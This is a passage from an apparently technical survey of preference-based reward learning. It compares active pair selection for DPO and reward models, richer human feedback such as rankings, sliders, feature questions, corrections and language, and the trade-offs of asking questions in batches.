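| InfoMax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | 13.7 | 10.0 |

DeltaQwen always pairs a reply from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, and assumes the larger model's reply is better.

With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better policies than 60,000 random ones. The claim of equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the data is based on this finding. More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the replies, but DRTS also led on the other three. Reward models needed more data, about 40,000 comparisons, to match the full dataset without active selection.

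One possible explanation for the disagreement is that comparing replies of similar quality is better for training an accurate reward model, while comparing replies of very different quality is better for training a good policy. The results only partly support this explanation. InfoMax, which seeks comparisons with uncertain answers, did about as well as random selection for reward models and worse for policies, so seeking uncertainty was less harmful when the aim was a reward model. But DeltaUCB produced the best reward model and one of the best policies, while double Thompson sampling, which tends to compare two strong replies, did worse than random selection on both.

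Variety seems to matter more for reward models than closeness. DeltaQwen had large gaps but always compared the same two models, and it produced the worst reward model in the table. Random selection, which covers many kinds of reply, produced a much better one.

DeltaQwen uses no labels, so its success in training policies shows that a policy can learn from a pair even when the answer tells the learner nothing new about the reward function. At the start of DPO training, the implicit reward gap is zero for every pair, so each reply has a predicted probability of one half of being preferred, even when the answer is obvious. If the judge prefers reply A with probability $p$, the first update pushes the policy towards A by an average of $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$. That is 0.05 for a near-tie with $p = 0.55$, and 0.45 for a clear case with $p = 0.95$.

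The better reply in such a pair may also come from a model much stronger than the policy being trained, in which case it works partly like a demonstration. This can't happen when the policy writes both replies itself. The difference helps explain why large gaps worked so well for Melikidze and colleagues but not for Oh and colleagues, whose rule chose among the policy's own replies and measured the gap by what the policy had already learned.

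The DeepMind algorithm uses both kinds of pair. It asks the simulated person about the replies on which its ensemble disagrees, then trains the policy on those and on the replies its reward model scores highest and lowest. The second kind of pair needs no new answers. With DPO, the policy is trained on the same comparisons that people answer, so a single rule has to select pairs for both asking and training.

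Which selection rule works best also depends on the training formula. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related methods, IPO and SimPO, random selection and double Thompson sampling did very well, but only with large datasets. DRTS and DeltaUCB still reached their best results with far fewer comparisons. DeltaQwen, which had worked best with DPO, fell well behind.

### When selection has helped so far

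Selection has worked best when the learner could estimate its uncertainty separately from the policy's confidence. Asghari et al. and Melikidze et al. used ensembles for this, and Lin et al. used changes in the model's weights. The chosen pairs also have to suit the way the policy learns from them. InfoMax had a separate uncertainty estimate but still produced poor policies with DPO.

The successful methods had many pairs to choose from. The DeepMind learner picked one pair in 120 for each prompt, Lin and colleagues picked one in 60 overall, and the pool of 30 models gave 435 pairs per prompt. A learner with only two replies to each prompt can choose among prompts, but it can't replace a pair it would learn little from with a better one for the same prompt.

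The effect of model size on this benefit is less clear. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models learn so much in pretraining that random replies are already informative enough. But their largest model had 7 billion parameters, and selection helped the DeepMind model with 9 billion, so strong pretraining alone doesn't make selection useless. None of these studies trained a policy with 70 billion parameters or more, so selection may or may not help at that size.

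All five studies took their training labels from programs, so the savings in human answers are still estimates. The DeepMind simulator becomes less reliable only when two replies have similar rewards. People also make more mistakes when replies are long or technical, and an ensemble may disagree most about those replies. If the selected questions were ones that labellers answered correctly 75% of the time instead of 83%, the most information each answer could provide would fall from 0.35 bits to 0.19, and the learner would need nearly twice as many answers for the same information.

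## Which richer questions get more out of each answer?

The answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information, however well the learner chooses the comparison. The answer to a question with more possible answers can carry more, but such a question usually takes the person more effort to answer, and the learner needs a way to interpret the response.

### Picking the best or ranking them all

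The smallest change is to show Ruth more than two summaries. If she picks the best of $K$, her answer carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits. If she ranks them all, it carries at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits. Most of her work is reading, so the last column gives each limit divided by the number of summaries she reads.

| Question | Most bits per answer | Most bits per summary read |
|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
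| Best of 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Best of 9 | 3.2 | 0.35 |
| Rank 4 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Rank 9 | 18.5 | 2.1 |

Picking the best of four gives no more information per summary read than an ordinary comparison, and picking the best of nine gives less. A full ranking gives more because Ruth compares each summary she reads with several others. But in the worst case, sorting nine summaries takes at least 19 pairwise decisions, because each decision yields at most one bit. So rankings help most with long texts, where reading takes much longer than deciding.

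Developers often split a ranking into pairs for training, but the 6 pairs from four summaries contain less information than 6 independent comparisons. Those comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those outcomes correspond to an order of the four summaries. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. For nine summaries, the 36 pairs carry at most 18.5 bits. Mistakes are also linked, since misreading one of nine summaries can put up to eight pairs in the wrong order.

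The *Plackett-Luce model* extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings without this double counting. It treats a ranking as a series of best-of choices, each from the options that remain:

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)} + e^{r(C)}} \times \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(B)} + e^{r(C)}}$$

Suppose a learner is estimating whether summary A is one point better than three others or only equal to them, and Ruth picks A as the best of the four. She would pick A 48% of the time if it were better and 25% of the time if it were equal, so her answer nearly doubles the odds that A is better. A learner that mistakenly counted her choice as three independent wins for A would more than triple those odds. OpenAI's researchers had a related problem with InstructGPT when they shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they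 trained on the pairs from each ranking together instead.

The limits are consistent with results from Palan and colleagues' driving task, where 10 rankings of three options, which carry at most 26 bits in total, did at least about as well as 20 ordinary comparisons.

### How much better?

People who compare two attempts usually know whether the choice was close. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) lets them express this with a slider that runs from −1, a strong preference for one robot path, to 1, a strong preference for the other. With steps of 0.1, the slider has 21 positions, so an answer carries up to 4.4 bits. With steps of 1, it has only the two ends and the middle, which is the same as a comparison with an "about equal" button.

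If the person makes no errors, the position of the slider is

$$\psi = \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{c}$$

cut off at −1 and 1. The constant $c$ is the difference in reward at which this person pushes the slider all the way. An ordinary choice only shows on which side of a dividing line the weights lie, while a slider position short of the ends places them exactly on a line.

Suppose again that Ruth's reward is accuracy plus $w$ times brevity. Summary A is one point more accurate and B is two points briefer, so the difference in reward is $1 - 2w$. If $c$ is 1 and she sets the slider to 0.4, then $w$ is 0.3. Seven perfect comparisons would have narrowed $w$ only to a range about 0.01 wide. In practice the learner doesn't know $c$, because some people use the ends of the slider much more readily than others, but a second question lets it find $w$ anyway. If B is only one point briefer and she sets the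 slider to 0.7, then the ratio of the two differences, $(1 - w)/(1 - 2w)$, must equal $0.7/0.4$, so $w$ is 0.3 whatever $c$ is.

Real people place sliders less exactly than this. If Ruth uses the whole scale evenly and her typical error is 0.1, an answer carries about 2.3 bits. With a typical error of 0.2, it carries about 1.3 bits, and each further doubling of the error removes roughly another bit until the error approaches the width of the scale.

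Wilde and colleagues prove that, for the same questions and error-free answers, the worst estimate consistent with the slider positions is at least as accurate as the worst estimate consistent with plain choices. This follows almost by definition, because a slider position also shows which option the person chose. The proof doesn't cover noisy sliders, so the evidence for those comes from experiments. In a driving simulation and two user studies with a robot arm that served drinks, sliders led to significantly better learning than choices.

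### Equal, or impossible to compare?

An "about equal" answer can mean two different things. Ruth may find two summaries equally good in every way, or she may be unable to say which she prefers because one is much more accurate and the other much briefer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth answer, "incomparable", for the second case. This raises the maximum information per answer from 1.58 bits to 2.

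The model gives each attempt a separate reward for every objective. The chance of a clear preference grows with the sum of the reward differences between two attempts, while the chance of "incomparable" grows with how much those differences conflict. With one choice of constants that meets the paper's conditions, Ruth prefers a summary 88% of the time if it is 3 points better on both of two objectives. If it is 3 points better on one and 3 points worse on the other, she calls the pair incomparable 95% of the time. If the summaries score the same on both, "about equal" is the most likely answer. A Bradley-Terry model that summed the two objectives would predict an even choice in both of the last two cases.

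The extra answer makes learning harder in other respects. The developers have to know how many objectives there are. The paper also proves that no model with the required behaviour has a convex training loss, so a learner that keeps reducing its loss can end up with a poor estimate. Finally, the learner finds a set of trade-offs but no single best policy, so a system that needs one still has to find out how Ruth would settle the conflict.

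### Do numerical scores save a factor of 24?

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, claim a much larger saving from replacing comparisons with scores. Their method, CU-DPO, prompts a model to solve each of 450 maths problems eight times, using a different strategy each time. A language model with 7 billion parameters then scores each solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. The paper proves that finding the order of $K$ solutions takes on the order of $K^2 \log K$ comparisons but only $K$ scores, a ratio of $K \log K$, or about 24 for eight solutions.

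The proof assumes that the learner draws pairs at random, with repetition, until it has seen every possible pair. Eight solutions form 28 pairs, and seeing them all this way takes about 110 draws on average. If the answers are error-free, though, the learner needs only the seven pairs of neighbours in the ranking to know the order, and seeing those takes about 73 random draws on average. It can also avoid repeats, without waiting for any answers, by listing the 28 pairs in advance.

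| How the learner orders eight solutions | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Random pairs until it has seen all 28 | about 110 on average |
| Random pairs until the order is certain | about 73 on average |
| Each pair once | 28 |
| Merge sort, choosing each pair from earlier answers | at most 17 |
| One exact score per solution | 8 |

Compared with sorting, scores therefore save a factor of about two. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that sorting needs only about $K \log K$ comparisons, but object that it requires waiting for each answer and assumes the answers contain no errors. Both objections are fair, but the score-based result also assumes exact scores, which people don't give. For example, on a seven-point scale, at least two of eight solutions must get the same score.

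The measured saving was smaller still. On three models, Mohsin and colleagues trained CU-DPO and ordinary DPO on increasing shares of the data for their method's second stage. With a quarter of the data, ordinary DPO was ahead by about one percentage point, which they attribute to having too few examples to calibrate the scores. With all the data, CU-DPO led by 2.2 to 2.5 points. By interpolation, CU-DPO needed about 78% of the data to match ordinary DPO trained on all of it. The scores came from a program, so the experiment doesn't show how much data people's scores would save.

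### Response time

People also reveal the strength of a preference by how quickly they choose. Recording the time asks nothing more of them. Psychologists often describe quick choices with a *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence for one option over the other builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold. The larger the difference in reward $\Delta$, the faster the evidence builds. In the simplest version, scaled so that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average decision time is proportional to

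$$\frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{\Delta}$$

| Difference in reward | Chance of picking the better one | Decision time, compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% |
| 11 | 99.998% | 18% |

Choices are most informative about small gaps in preference, so response times help most with large ones. Estimating a gap of 10 with a standard error of 1 takes about 22,000 choices, but it would take only about 20 response times if the model were exactly right and the learner knew the person's threshold. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) builds a learning method on a model of this type and also finds that response times add most when preferences are strong.

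For long texts, most of this advantage disappears. Suppose Ruth takes five seconds to decide between two equally good summaries after reading both. She would then decide in 1 second when the gap is 10 and in 0.91 seconds when it is 11. If her reading time varies by 10 seconds from pair to pair and the learner can't separate it from her decision time, the learner needs about 12,000 answers to detect that difference with the same precision. A quick answer may also mean that she didn't read the summaries. Short clips, like the ones Christiano and colleagues used, suit the method better.

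### Asking which feature mattered

A comparison can yield more information if people also give a reason for their choice. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) used this approach in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* with a simulated car whose reward had seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars. People chose between two ways of driving and then named the feature most responsible for their choice. The second answer raises the maximum information from each question from 1 bit to 3.8 bits.

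Asking people why they prefer one option can make even an obvious comparison useful. Suppose summary A is one point more accurate and two points more formal than B, and Ruth likes both qualities. She will probably pick A, as the learner could have predicted. But if she says accuracy was the main reason, one point of accuracy must matter more to her than two points of formality, so the learner can infer that she gives accuracy more than twice the weight of formality.

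In simulations with 20 different reward functions, the learner that also asked about features found the true weights faster, whether the answers were perfect or noisy. Ten people then answered 20 questions of each type. They compared the two resulting driving styles in 10 new situations and chose the one learned with feature questions 74% of the time. The study gave both methods the same number of questions but did not give them equal time.

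The feature questions also seem to have made the comparisons more reliable. In a small pilot study, the estimated reliability $\beta$ was 1.6 for people who only compared and 5.65 for people who also named a feature. At a reward difference of 1, the first group would pick the better option 83% of the time and the second more than 99%. Basu and colleagues suggest that this was partly because their algorithm chose pairs that differed in only a few features. Most users also thought that naming a feature had helped them compare.

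Letting simulated people answer "I don't know" to the feature question helped when several features mattered about equally. For one set of true weights, the probability the learner assigned to them after 40 questions rose from 0.012 to 0.016. When the learner also accounted for such answers in choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.003. That learner chose questions by volume removal, which can give its highest score to two identical options. Basu and colleagues suspect that this rule works badly with their model of skipped answers.

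Feature questions work only if people understand the features. Ruth can say that accuracy mattered most to her, but she can't say which of the 4,096 numbers inside a language model's reward model mattered most.

### Marking the part that went wrong

Another way to ask why is to have the person mark where the answer goes wrong. If Ruth reads a ten-step solution and marks the first wrong step, or says there is none, she chooses among 11 possible answers, which can give up to about 3.5 bits. A verdict on the whole solution gives at most one bit, and if the verdict is "wrong", the learner still has to work out which step caused it. Marking every step as right or wrong gives up to 10 bits but requires ten judgements. In a summary, she could highlight an invented fact.

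Marking where an error is takes little extra effort when the person has to find it anyway to judge the solution. It takes more when the problem has no single location, as when a summary is too long but no one sentence is at fault.

Step-DPO, a version of DPO, trains on pairs of solutions that are identical up to a certain step, after which one continues correctly and the other doesn't. Mohsin and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 65.3%, 43.2% and 39.4% of the problems in three maths sets when trained with ordinary DPO, and 66.8%, 44.3% and 40.1% when trained with Step-DPO.

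These small gains varied with the type of problem. Averaged over seven models, Step-DPO training raised the share of problems solved by 3.8 percentage points when several strategies worked about equally well. Marking a faulty step doesn't help much if the whole approach is wrong, and the gain was only 2.1 points on problems where the choice of strategy made a large difference.

### Corrections and interventions

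A person who makes a correction fixes the fault instead of only pointing it out. If Ruth changes one word in a 40-word summary, the position of the change can carry up to 5.3 bits, and the new word adds more. The learner can also infer that she prefers the edited version to the original. It can less safely infer that she likes the words she left alone, because people often stop editing once a text is good enough.

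Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use corrections to train a simulated car. Their method, PPL, works like this:

1. The policy proposes an action, and a simple model of the car's motion predicts where repeating that action would take it over the next second.
2. The person sees the predicted path on the screen and takes over if it leads to a crash or off the road.
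3. The learner imitates the person's action in the situation where they took over.
4. It also assumes that the person would prefer that action to the policy's own at each of the next few predicted positions, and trains on these assumed comparisons.

In the driving task, the learner used four predicted positions, so each corrected action produced four additional comparisons. Like the pairs in a ranking, these come from a single answer, but they also depend on the assumption in step 4, which is less likely to hold for positions further ahead. If someone steers left to avoid a parked car, steering left is probably still right a few tenths of a second later. After a full second on the original path, they might have to brake hard instead.

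Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's shortfall that reflects this trade-off. Looking further ahead lowers one term of the bound by covering more of the dangerous situations the policy may get into, but raises the other by producing more wrong comparisons. In their tests, success rates rose as the number of predicted positions increased from two to four, and eventually fell with longer horizons.

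With human drivers, PPL needed less correction than other methods and produced a better policy. Each method that used interventions trained for 10,000 steps.

| Method | Steps in which the person drove | Success rate on new roads |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded driving | 20,000 | 0% |
| Thrifty-DAgger, which asks for help when it expects trouble | 3,200 | 45% |
| PVP, which learns from interventions without looking ahead | 4,900 | 46% |
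| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |

In a separate test with a program as the expert, PPL reached 81% success. This fell to 36% when the learner used only half of each assumed comparison, imitating the expert's action at the predicted positions without learning to avoid its own.

The number of corrected steps understates the human effort. The person drove for 29% of the steps but had to watch the screen for the whole 12-minute session. All the experiments also took place in simulation, where a mistaken intervention has no real-world consequences.

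### Feedback in words

A sentence such as "move farther from the stove" can name both a feature and a direction, but a learner can use it only after learning what it means for the robot's behaviour. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, train one network to turn movements into lists of numbers and another to do the same for sentences. Each training example pairs two movements with a sentence that describes how they differ. After training, adding the numbers for "move faster" to those for a movement gives the numbers for a faster movement.

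Each remark from a person then becomes two sets of comparisons:

- The learner assumes that the person prefers the imagined, improved movement to the one they saw.
- It also assumes that they prefer it to the movements that other remarks would have produced, since they could have asked for any of those changes and didn't.

In the simulations, learning from both kinds of comparison worked better than learning from either alone. Using remarks to learn a lasting reward function also worked better than adjusting the movement after each remark without using earlier ones. The simpler method improved the movement at first, but then sometimes cycled among movements that were good but not the best.

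Ten people then trained a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each person gave 20 comparisons and 20 answers in words, and half started with each method. They rated the movements learned from words higher over the course of training. Answering in words also took 11.3% less time per question, including typing, because people watched one movement instead of two and didn't have to struggle to choose between movements that were about equally good.

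| People satisfied with | Words | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Although people could type whatever they liked, the learner could use only a small part of what they typed. The researchers built the training sentences from three features: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and how well it picked up the spoon. If each can go up or down, a sentence has one of six basic meanings and carries at most 2.6 bits. Hirota and colleagues note that their method can't yet handle a remark about several features at once, an object that wasn't in the training data or a vague request such as "Be careful around that stove."

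Choosing which movement to show next helped a little more, but not significantly. The pool held only 32 movements and each person saw 20 of them, so random selection was unlikely to do badly.

In theory, the gain from words can be much larger. *Provably Learning from Language Feedback* (2025) shows that in some tasks, learning from informative feedback takes exponentially fewer attempts than learning from rewards alone. Suppose a learner has to guess a ten-digit code. If it is told only "right" or "wrong", it may need ten billion guesses. If it is told which digits are correct, ten guesses are enough, because it can try all zeros, then all ones, and so on, and keep the digits marked correct.

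The comparison is extreme because "wrong" carries almost no information when nearly every guess is wrong. The advantage also depends on what information the verbal feedback contains and whether the learner can check which codes are consistent with it. "Not quite, try again" would help the learner no more than "wrong".

### Information per minute

Suppose Ruth takes 30 seconds to compare two summaries and is right 83% of the time. Each answer then gives at most 0.35 bits, or 0.7 bits per minute. Asking her which of seven features mattered most takes another 15 seconds. If she names the right one half of the time and spreads her mistakes evenly over the other six, that answer adds about 0.51 bits and raises the total to 1.15 bits per minute. The feature question still increases the bits per minute if she is right only a little over a third of the time.

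If she names features at random, her second answer adds nothing and the rate falls to 0.47 bits per minute. Worse, if the learner still assumes she is right half of the time, it treats each random answer as six-to-one evidence for the named feature over any other, and a few such answers can outweigh many good comparisons. Repeating some feature questions and checking whether her answers agree can guard against this, but it also takes time.

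Richer questions can also require preparation. For the robot arm, Hirota and colleagues had to collect 321 movements and 496 sentences before the learner could interpret remarks. Saving 11.3% on each question makes up for that work only if many people use the same system.

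## What does asking in batches save?

Asking in batches reduces the number of rounds, and so the time a learner spends waiting for answers and retraining. It usually requires more answers in total, because the learner has to choose every question in a batch before seeing any of the answers.

Suppose Ruth's ideal length for a summary is one of 1,024 levels, and she can say without error whether her ideal is above any given level. A learner that asks one question at a time halves the range with each answer and finds the level in 10 rounds. If it has only two rounds, it asks 31 questions in the first to divide the levels into 32 blocks of 32. It then asks 31 more in the second to find the level within the right block. With a single round, it must ask about all 1,023 boundaries between levels.

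| Rounds | Questions per round | Total answers | Ruth's time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 7.5 minutes |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 31 minutes |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 8.5 hours |

Cutting the number of rounds from ten to two requires 52 more answers, and cutting it from two to one requires another 961. With $B$ rounds, each round needs about $1{,}024^{1/B}$ questions.

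The example depends on the kind of question Ruth is asked. If she could report the binary digits of her level, ten questions in a single round, one for each digit, would be enough. But comparing a shorter summary with a longer one only shows whether her level is above or below one point on the scale.

The example also leaves out noise and multiple dimensions, both of which can make batches relatively more efficient. If Ruth makes mistakes, the learner has to repeat questions, and it can ask all the repetitions in the same round. If it has to find ten weights and has pairs that isolate each one, it can ask about all ten in each round. Ten rounds of ten questions then give the same 100 answers as 100 rounds of one question.

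### Why the best questions repeat one another

When the learner was working out how much Ruth values brevity and formality, its best question compared a brief, casual summary with a long, formal one. That question was worth 0.67 bits, and a question about formality alone was worth 0.54. If the pool also contains a second pair of summaries with the same differences, that pair scores 0.67 too, so a learner that takes the two highest scores asks the same question twice.

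| How the learner picks two questions | Sum of their separate scores | Bits gained on average |
|---|---|---|
| The two highest scores | 1.34 | 0.88 |
| The best question and the one about formality | 1.21 | 0.96 |
| One at a time, choosing the second after the first answer | | 1.03 |

The separate scores overstate the value of both batches, because each is calculated as if the learner had no other new answers. Scoring whole batches would fix this, but there are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose 10 questions from 200.

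### Spreading a batch out

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, avoid scoring whole batches by treating each question as a point, with the differences in features between its two attempts as coordinates. Similar questions then lie close together. From 500,000 random pairs, the learner keeps the 200 with the highest individual scores, and it chooses ten of those in one of three ways:

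- *Medoid selection* sorts the 200 points into ten clusters and asks the most central question in each.
- *Boundary medoid selection* does the same using only the points on the outer edge of the cloud, which tend to lie further apart.
- *Successive elimination* finds the two closest points, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten remain.

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, add a method based on a *determinantal point process*, a probability distribution over sets that favours sets whose members differ. For two questions with scores $q_1$ and $q_2$ and a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1, the probability of choosing them together is proportional to

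$$(q_1 q_2)^2 (1 - s^2)$$

Two identical questions have a similarity of 1, so they get a probability of zero. Two questions that each score 0.67 and have a similarity of 0.95 get 0.02. A pair with scores of 0.67 and 0.54 and a similarity of 0.3 gets 0.12, six times as much. For larger batches, the formula becomes the determinant of a table of scores and similarities. Finding the best set exactly is too slow, so the learner starts with one question and keeps adding the question that raises the determinant most.

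All these methods need a consistent order for the two attempts in a pair. Swapping the attempts reverses the sign of every feature difference, which can make the same question look like a very different one.

The 2024 experiments tested the methods with 100 random reward functions in each of five simulated robot tasks. The simulated people made no mistakes and answered 60 questions, or 90 in a task with more features. The determinantal method learned fastest in four tasks, and successive elimination learned fastest in the fifth. Taking the highest scores came last overall.

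### Computing time and answers

In Bıyık and Sadigh's tests, generating questions one at a time took 79 to 189 seconds per question, depending on the task. Generating them in batches of ten took 4 to 6 seconds per question, so the person waited less than a minute for ten questions. At those speeds, generating 60 single questions in the swimming task would take more than three hours. Even if batching doubled the number of questions needed, generating all 120 would take about 8 minutes.

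Batching alone can't explain the speed-up. Sharing one calculation among ten questions cuts computing time by at most a factor of ten, but it fell by factors of roughly 14 to 46. The batch methods also picked questions from a ready-made pool, while the one-at-a-time method designed each question from scratch. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that this may bias the comparison, but they argue that a one-at-a-time method would still be slow with a pool, because it has to update its belief after every answer.

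In an artificial task where the learner could produce any combination of features, asking one question at a time took the fewest answers. The batch methods came next, with successive elimination the best of them on average, and random questions did worst. In two other tasks, the one-at-a-time learner did badly, probably because its search for a good question got stuck, so those results are weak evidence about the effect of batching.

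Successive elimination has a theoretical guarantee, but with batches of ten, the guarantee allows ten times as many questions as asking one at a time. The highest-scoring question always survives elimination, and the proof assumes that the other nine questions in the batch contribute nothing.

Ten people also answered 150 questions in each of two tasks, in batches of ten. About 70 answers were enough to learn sensible driving and 100 to learn to toss an object at a basket. The researchers judged the behavior by eye and had no comparison group that answered one question at a time.

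### How few rounds are enough?

Much of the theory concerns *dueling bandits*, a problem in which a learner repeatedly compares two options from a fixed set while trying to find the best one. The cost is *regret*, which adds up how far the options it showed fell short of the best. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, study a learner that may make $T$ comparisons but can adapt only between $B$ rounds. Their simplest method works like this:

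1. The learner compares every pair of remaining options a few times.
2. It drops any option that clearly loses to another.
3. It makes the next round larger by a factor of $T^{1/B}$ comparisons per pair, and repeats.

The guaranteed regret contains the same factor and follows the same pattern as the example with 1,024 levels. For a million comparisons, it falls quickly with the first few extra rounds.

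| Rounds | $T^{1/B}$ for a million comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 |

With about $\log T$ rounds, the guarantee nearly matches the best known for a learner that adapts after every comparison. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the factor $T^{1/B}$ by more than a factor of about $B^2$.

That guarantee assumes only that one option beats each of the others more than half the time. Under the same assumption, *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) improves the regret bound from about $K^2 \log T$ to $K^2 \log^2 K + K \log T$ for $K$ options, still in about $\log T$ rounds. The improvement matters only in very long runs. With 100 options and constants ignored, the new bound is smaller only after about two billion comparisons.

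Regret is a natural measure for a search engine, because its users get poor results while it learns. A hired labeller loses nothing by judging two poor summaries, so the number of answers matters more. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) studies how to keep that number low when trials return numerical scores. The number of batches its method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of samples the problem requires, and a lower bound shows that this is almost the minimum.

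The logarithm appears because a learner can double its total number of answers each round when the difficulty of its problem isn't known in advance. Starting from 100 answers, it reaches about 100,000 in ten rounds, and it collects at most twice as many as it needed.

For reinforcement learning, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar rule:

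1. The learner draws a reward function from its belief, trains a policy for it, and records one attempt by that policy and one by a reference policy.
2. It repeats this without asking anyone, until the recorded pairs would multiply the determinant from D-optimal design by a chosen factor.
3. It selects the most informative of these pairs, and stops once they would raise the determinant as much as asking about every recorded pair.
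4. People answer the selected questions in parallel, and the learner updates its belief and the reference policy.

The learner's belief stays fixed within a batch, but its attempts still vary because it draws a new reward function each time. For ten weights and a million pairs of attempts, a factor of 2 gives at most about 166 rounds, if the features are scaled so that the constants inside the logarithm equal 1. The regret guarantee is then only 1.4 times as large as it would be without batches. A factor of 4 halves the number of rounds and makes the regret guarantee twice as large as it would be without batches.

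These guarantees save rounds but not necessarily answers. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, keeping regret this low takes a number of answers proportional to the number of pairs. But when they tested their method on balancing a pole on a cart, using simulated preferences, selecting pairs within each batch greatly reduced the number of answers, and the policy still performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. Agarwal and colleagues had allowed parallel questions for dueling bandits three years earlier, although Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe their own method as the first to do so in this kind of learning, even for dueling bandits.

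### Labellers and retraining

A learner that waits for each answer before asking the next question can keep only one labeller busy. Suppose a developer has 20 labellers who each make one comparison a minute, and retraining after each batch takes half an hour. Collecting 24,000 comparisons then takes this long:

| Comparisons per batch | Rounds | Labelling | Retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
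| 24,000 | 1 | 20 hours | 0.5 hours | 20.5 hours |
| 2,400 | 10 | 20 hours | 5 hours | 25 hours |
| 240 | 100 | 20 hours | 50 hours | 70 hours |
| 20 | 1,200 | 20 hours | 600 hours | 620 hours |

Ten rounds finish sooner than one only if better-chosen questions reduce the number of answers needed by more than 22.5%. A hundred rounds can't finish sooner, however good the questions are. If the developer cares more about keeping down the labellers' pay than about the finishing date, and the labellers can do other work during retraining, a much smaller reduction justifies the extra rounds.

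Splitting a batch among labellers also assumes that they have the same preferences. Twenty people can answer twenty questions in a minute, but if their tastes differ and the learner treats them as one person, it may choose its next batch to resolve disagreements that more answers won't remove.

The developer can't always choose the batch sizes. Labellers may work fixed shifts, or a contractor may return results once a week. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) analyses bandit problems in which each trial gives a numerical score and someone else sets the schedule. It measures how awkward a schedule is with a single number, $\alpha$, and proves that in some hard cases the regret of every method grows at least in proportion to $\alpha$, or even to $\alpha^{3/2}$.

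### Answers that go stale

Dueling-bandit theory assumes that the options stay the same across rounds. In RLHF, the policy changes between rounds, so old answers can become less useful even if they are still correct.

Suppose the first policy often leaves out the main point of a post. After training on Ruth's comparisons, it includes the main point, and its most common fault is now inventing details. If 5,000 comparisons were enough to correct the omission, a first batch of 25,000 has up to 20,000 more than that problem needed. The batch may contain few invented details, so the reward model has little basis for penalising them.

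Old comparisons can still stop the policy from returning to earlier faults, so there is a reason to keep them in the training data, as Stiennon and colleagues did. Old ratings are less safe to keep if Ruth's expectations have risen with the quality of the summaries.

Labelling delays have the same effect as large batches. Labellers can answer one batch while the learner trains on the previous one, which avoids idle time, but their answers then always concern a slightly older policy. This worked for Christiano and colleagues, whose clips took a few seconds to judge. But if answers take a week and the policy changes every day, the learner gets feedback on a policy that is seven versions old.

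### One large batch or several rounds?

One large batch is enough when early answers wouldn't change the later questions. For example, if a learner has estimated a weight with a standard error of 0.1 using 400 nearly even comparisons, it needs about 1,200 more to reach 0.05. These can use the same kind of pair, so the learner can ask all 1,200 at once.

A learner can sometimes do well with only two batches, the first of them small. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) includes a simple case with $T$ trials and two options whose average scores differ by a fixed amount. The learner tries both options in a first batch whose size grows only with $\log T$, then drops the clearly worse one and uses the other for the remaining trials. This keeps the regret close to the minimum.

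More rounds are worthwhile when each answer makes many later questions unnecessary. In the ranking task of Drago and colleagues, for example, choosing each comparison based on earlier answers could in principle cut the number of comparisons to about a tenth. More rounds are also worthwhile when the policy has changed enough to make new kinds of mistakes.

Very small batches can make each update unreliable. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested batches of 5, 10 and 20 pieces of feedback. Performance improved on 4 of 13 tasks with batches of 5, on 7 with batches of 10 and on 11 with batches of 20. The number of updates was fixed, so larger batches also gave the learner more feedback in total, and the test doesn't show that the learner would have done better with the same feedback in fewer rounds.

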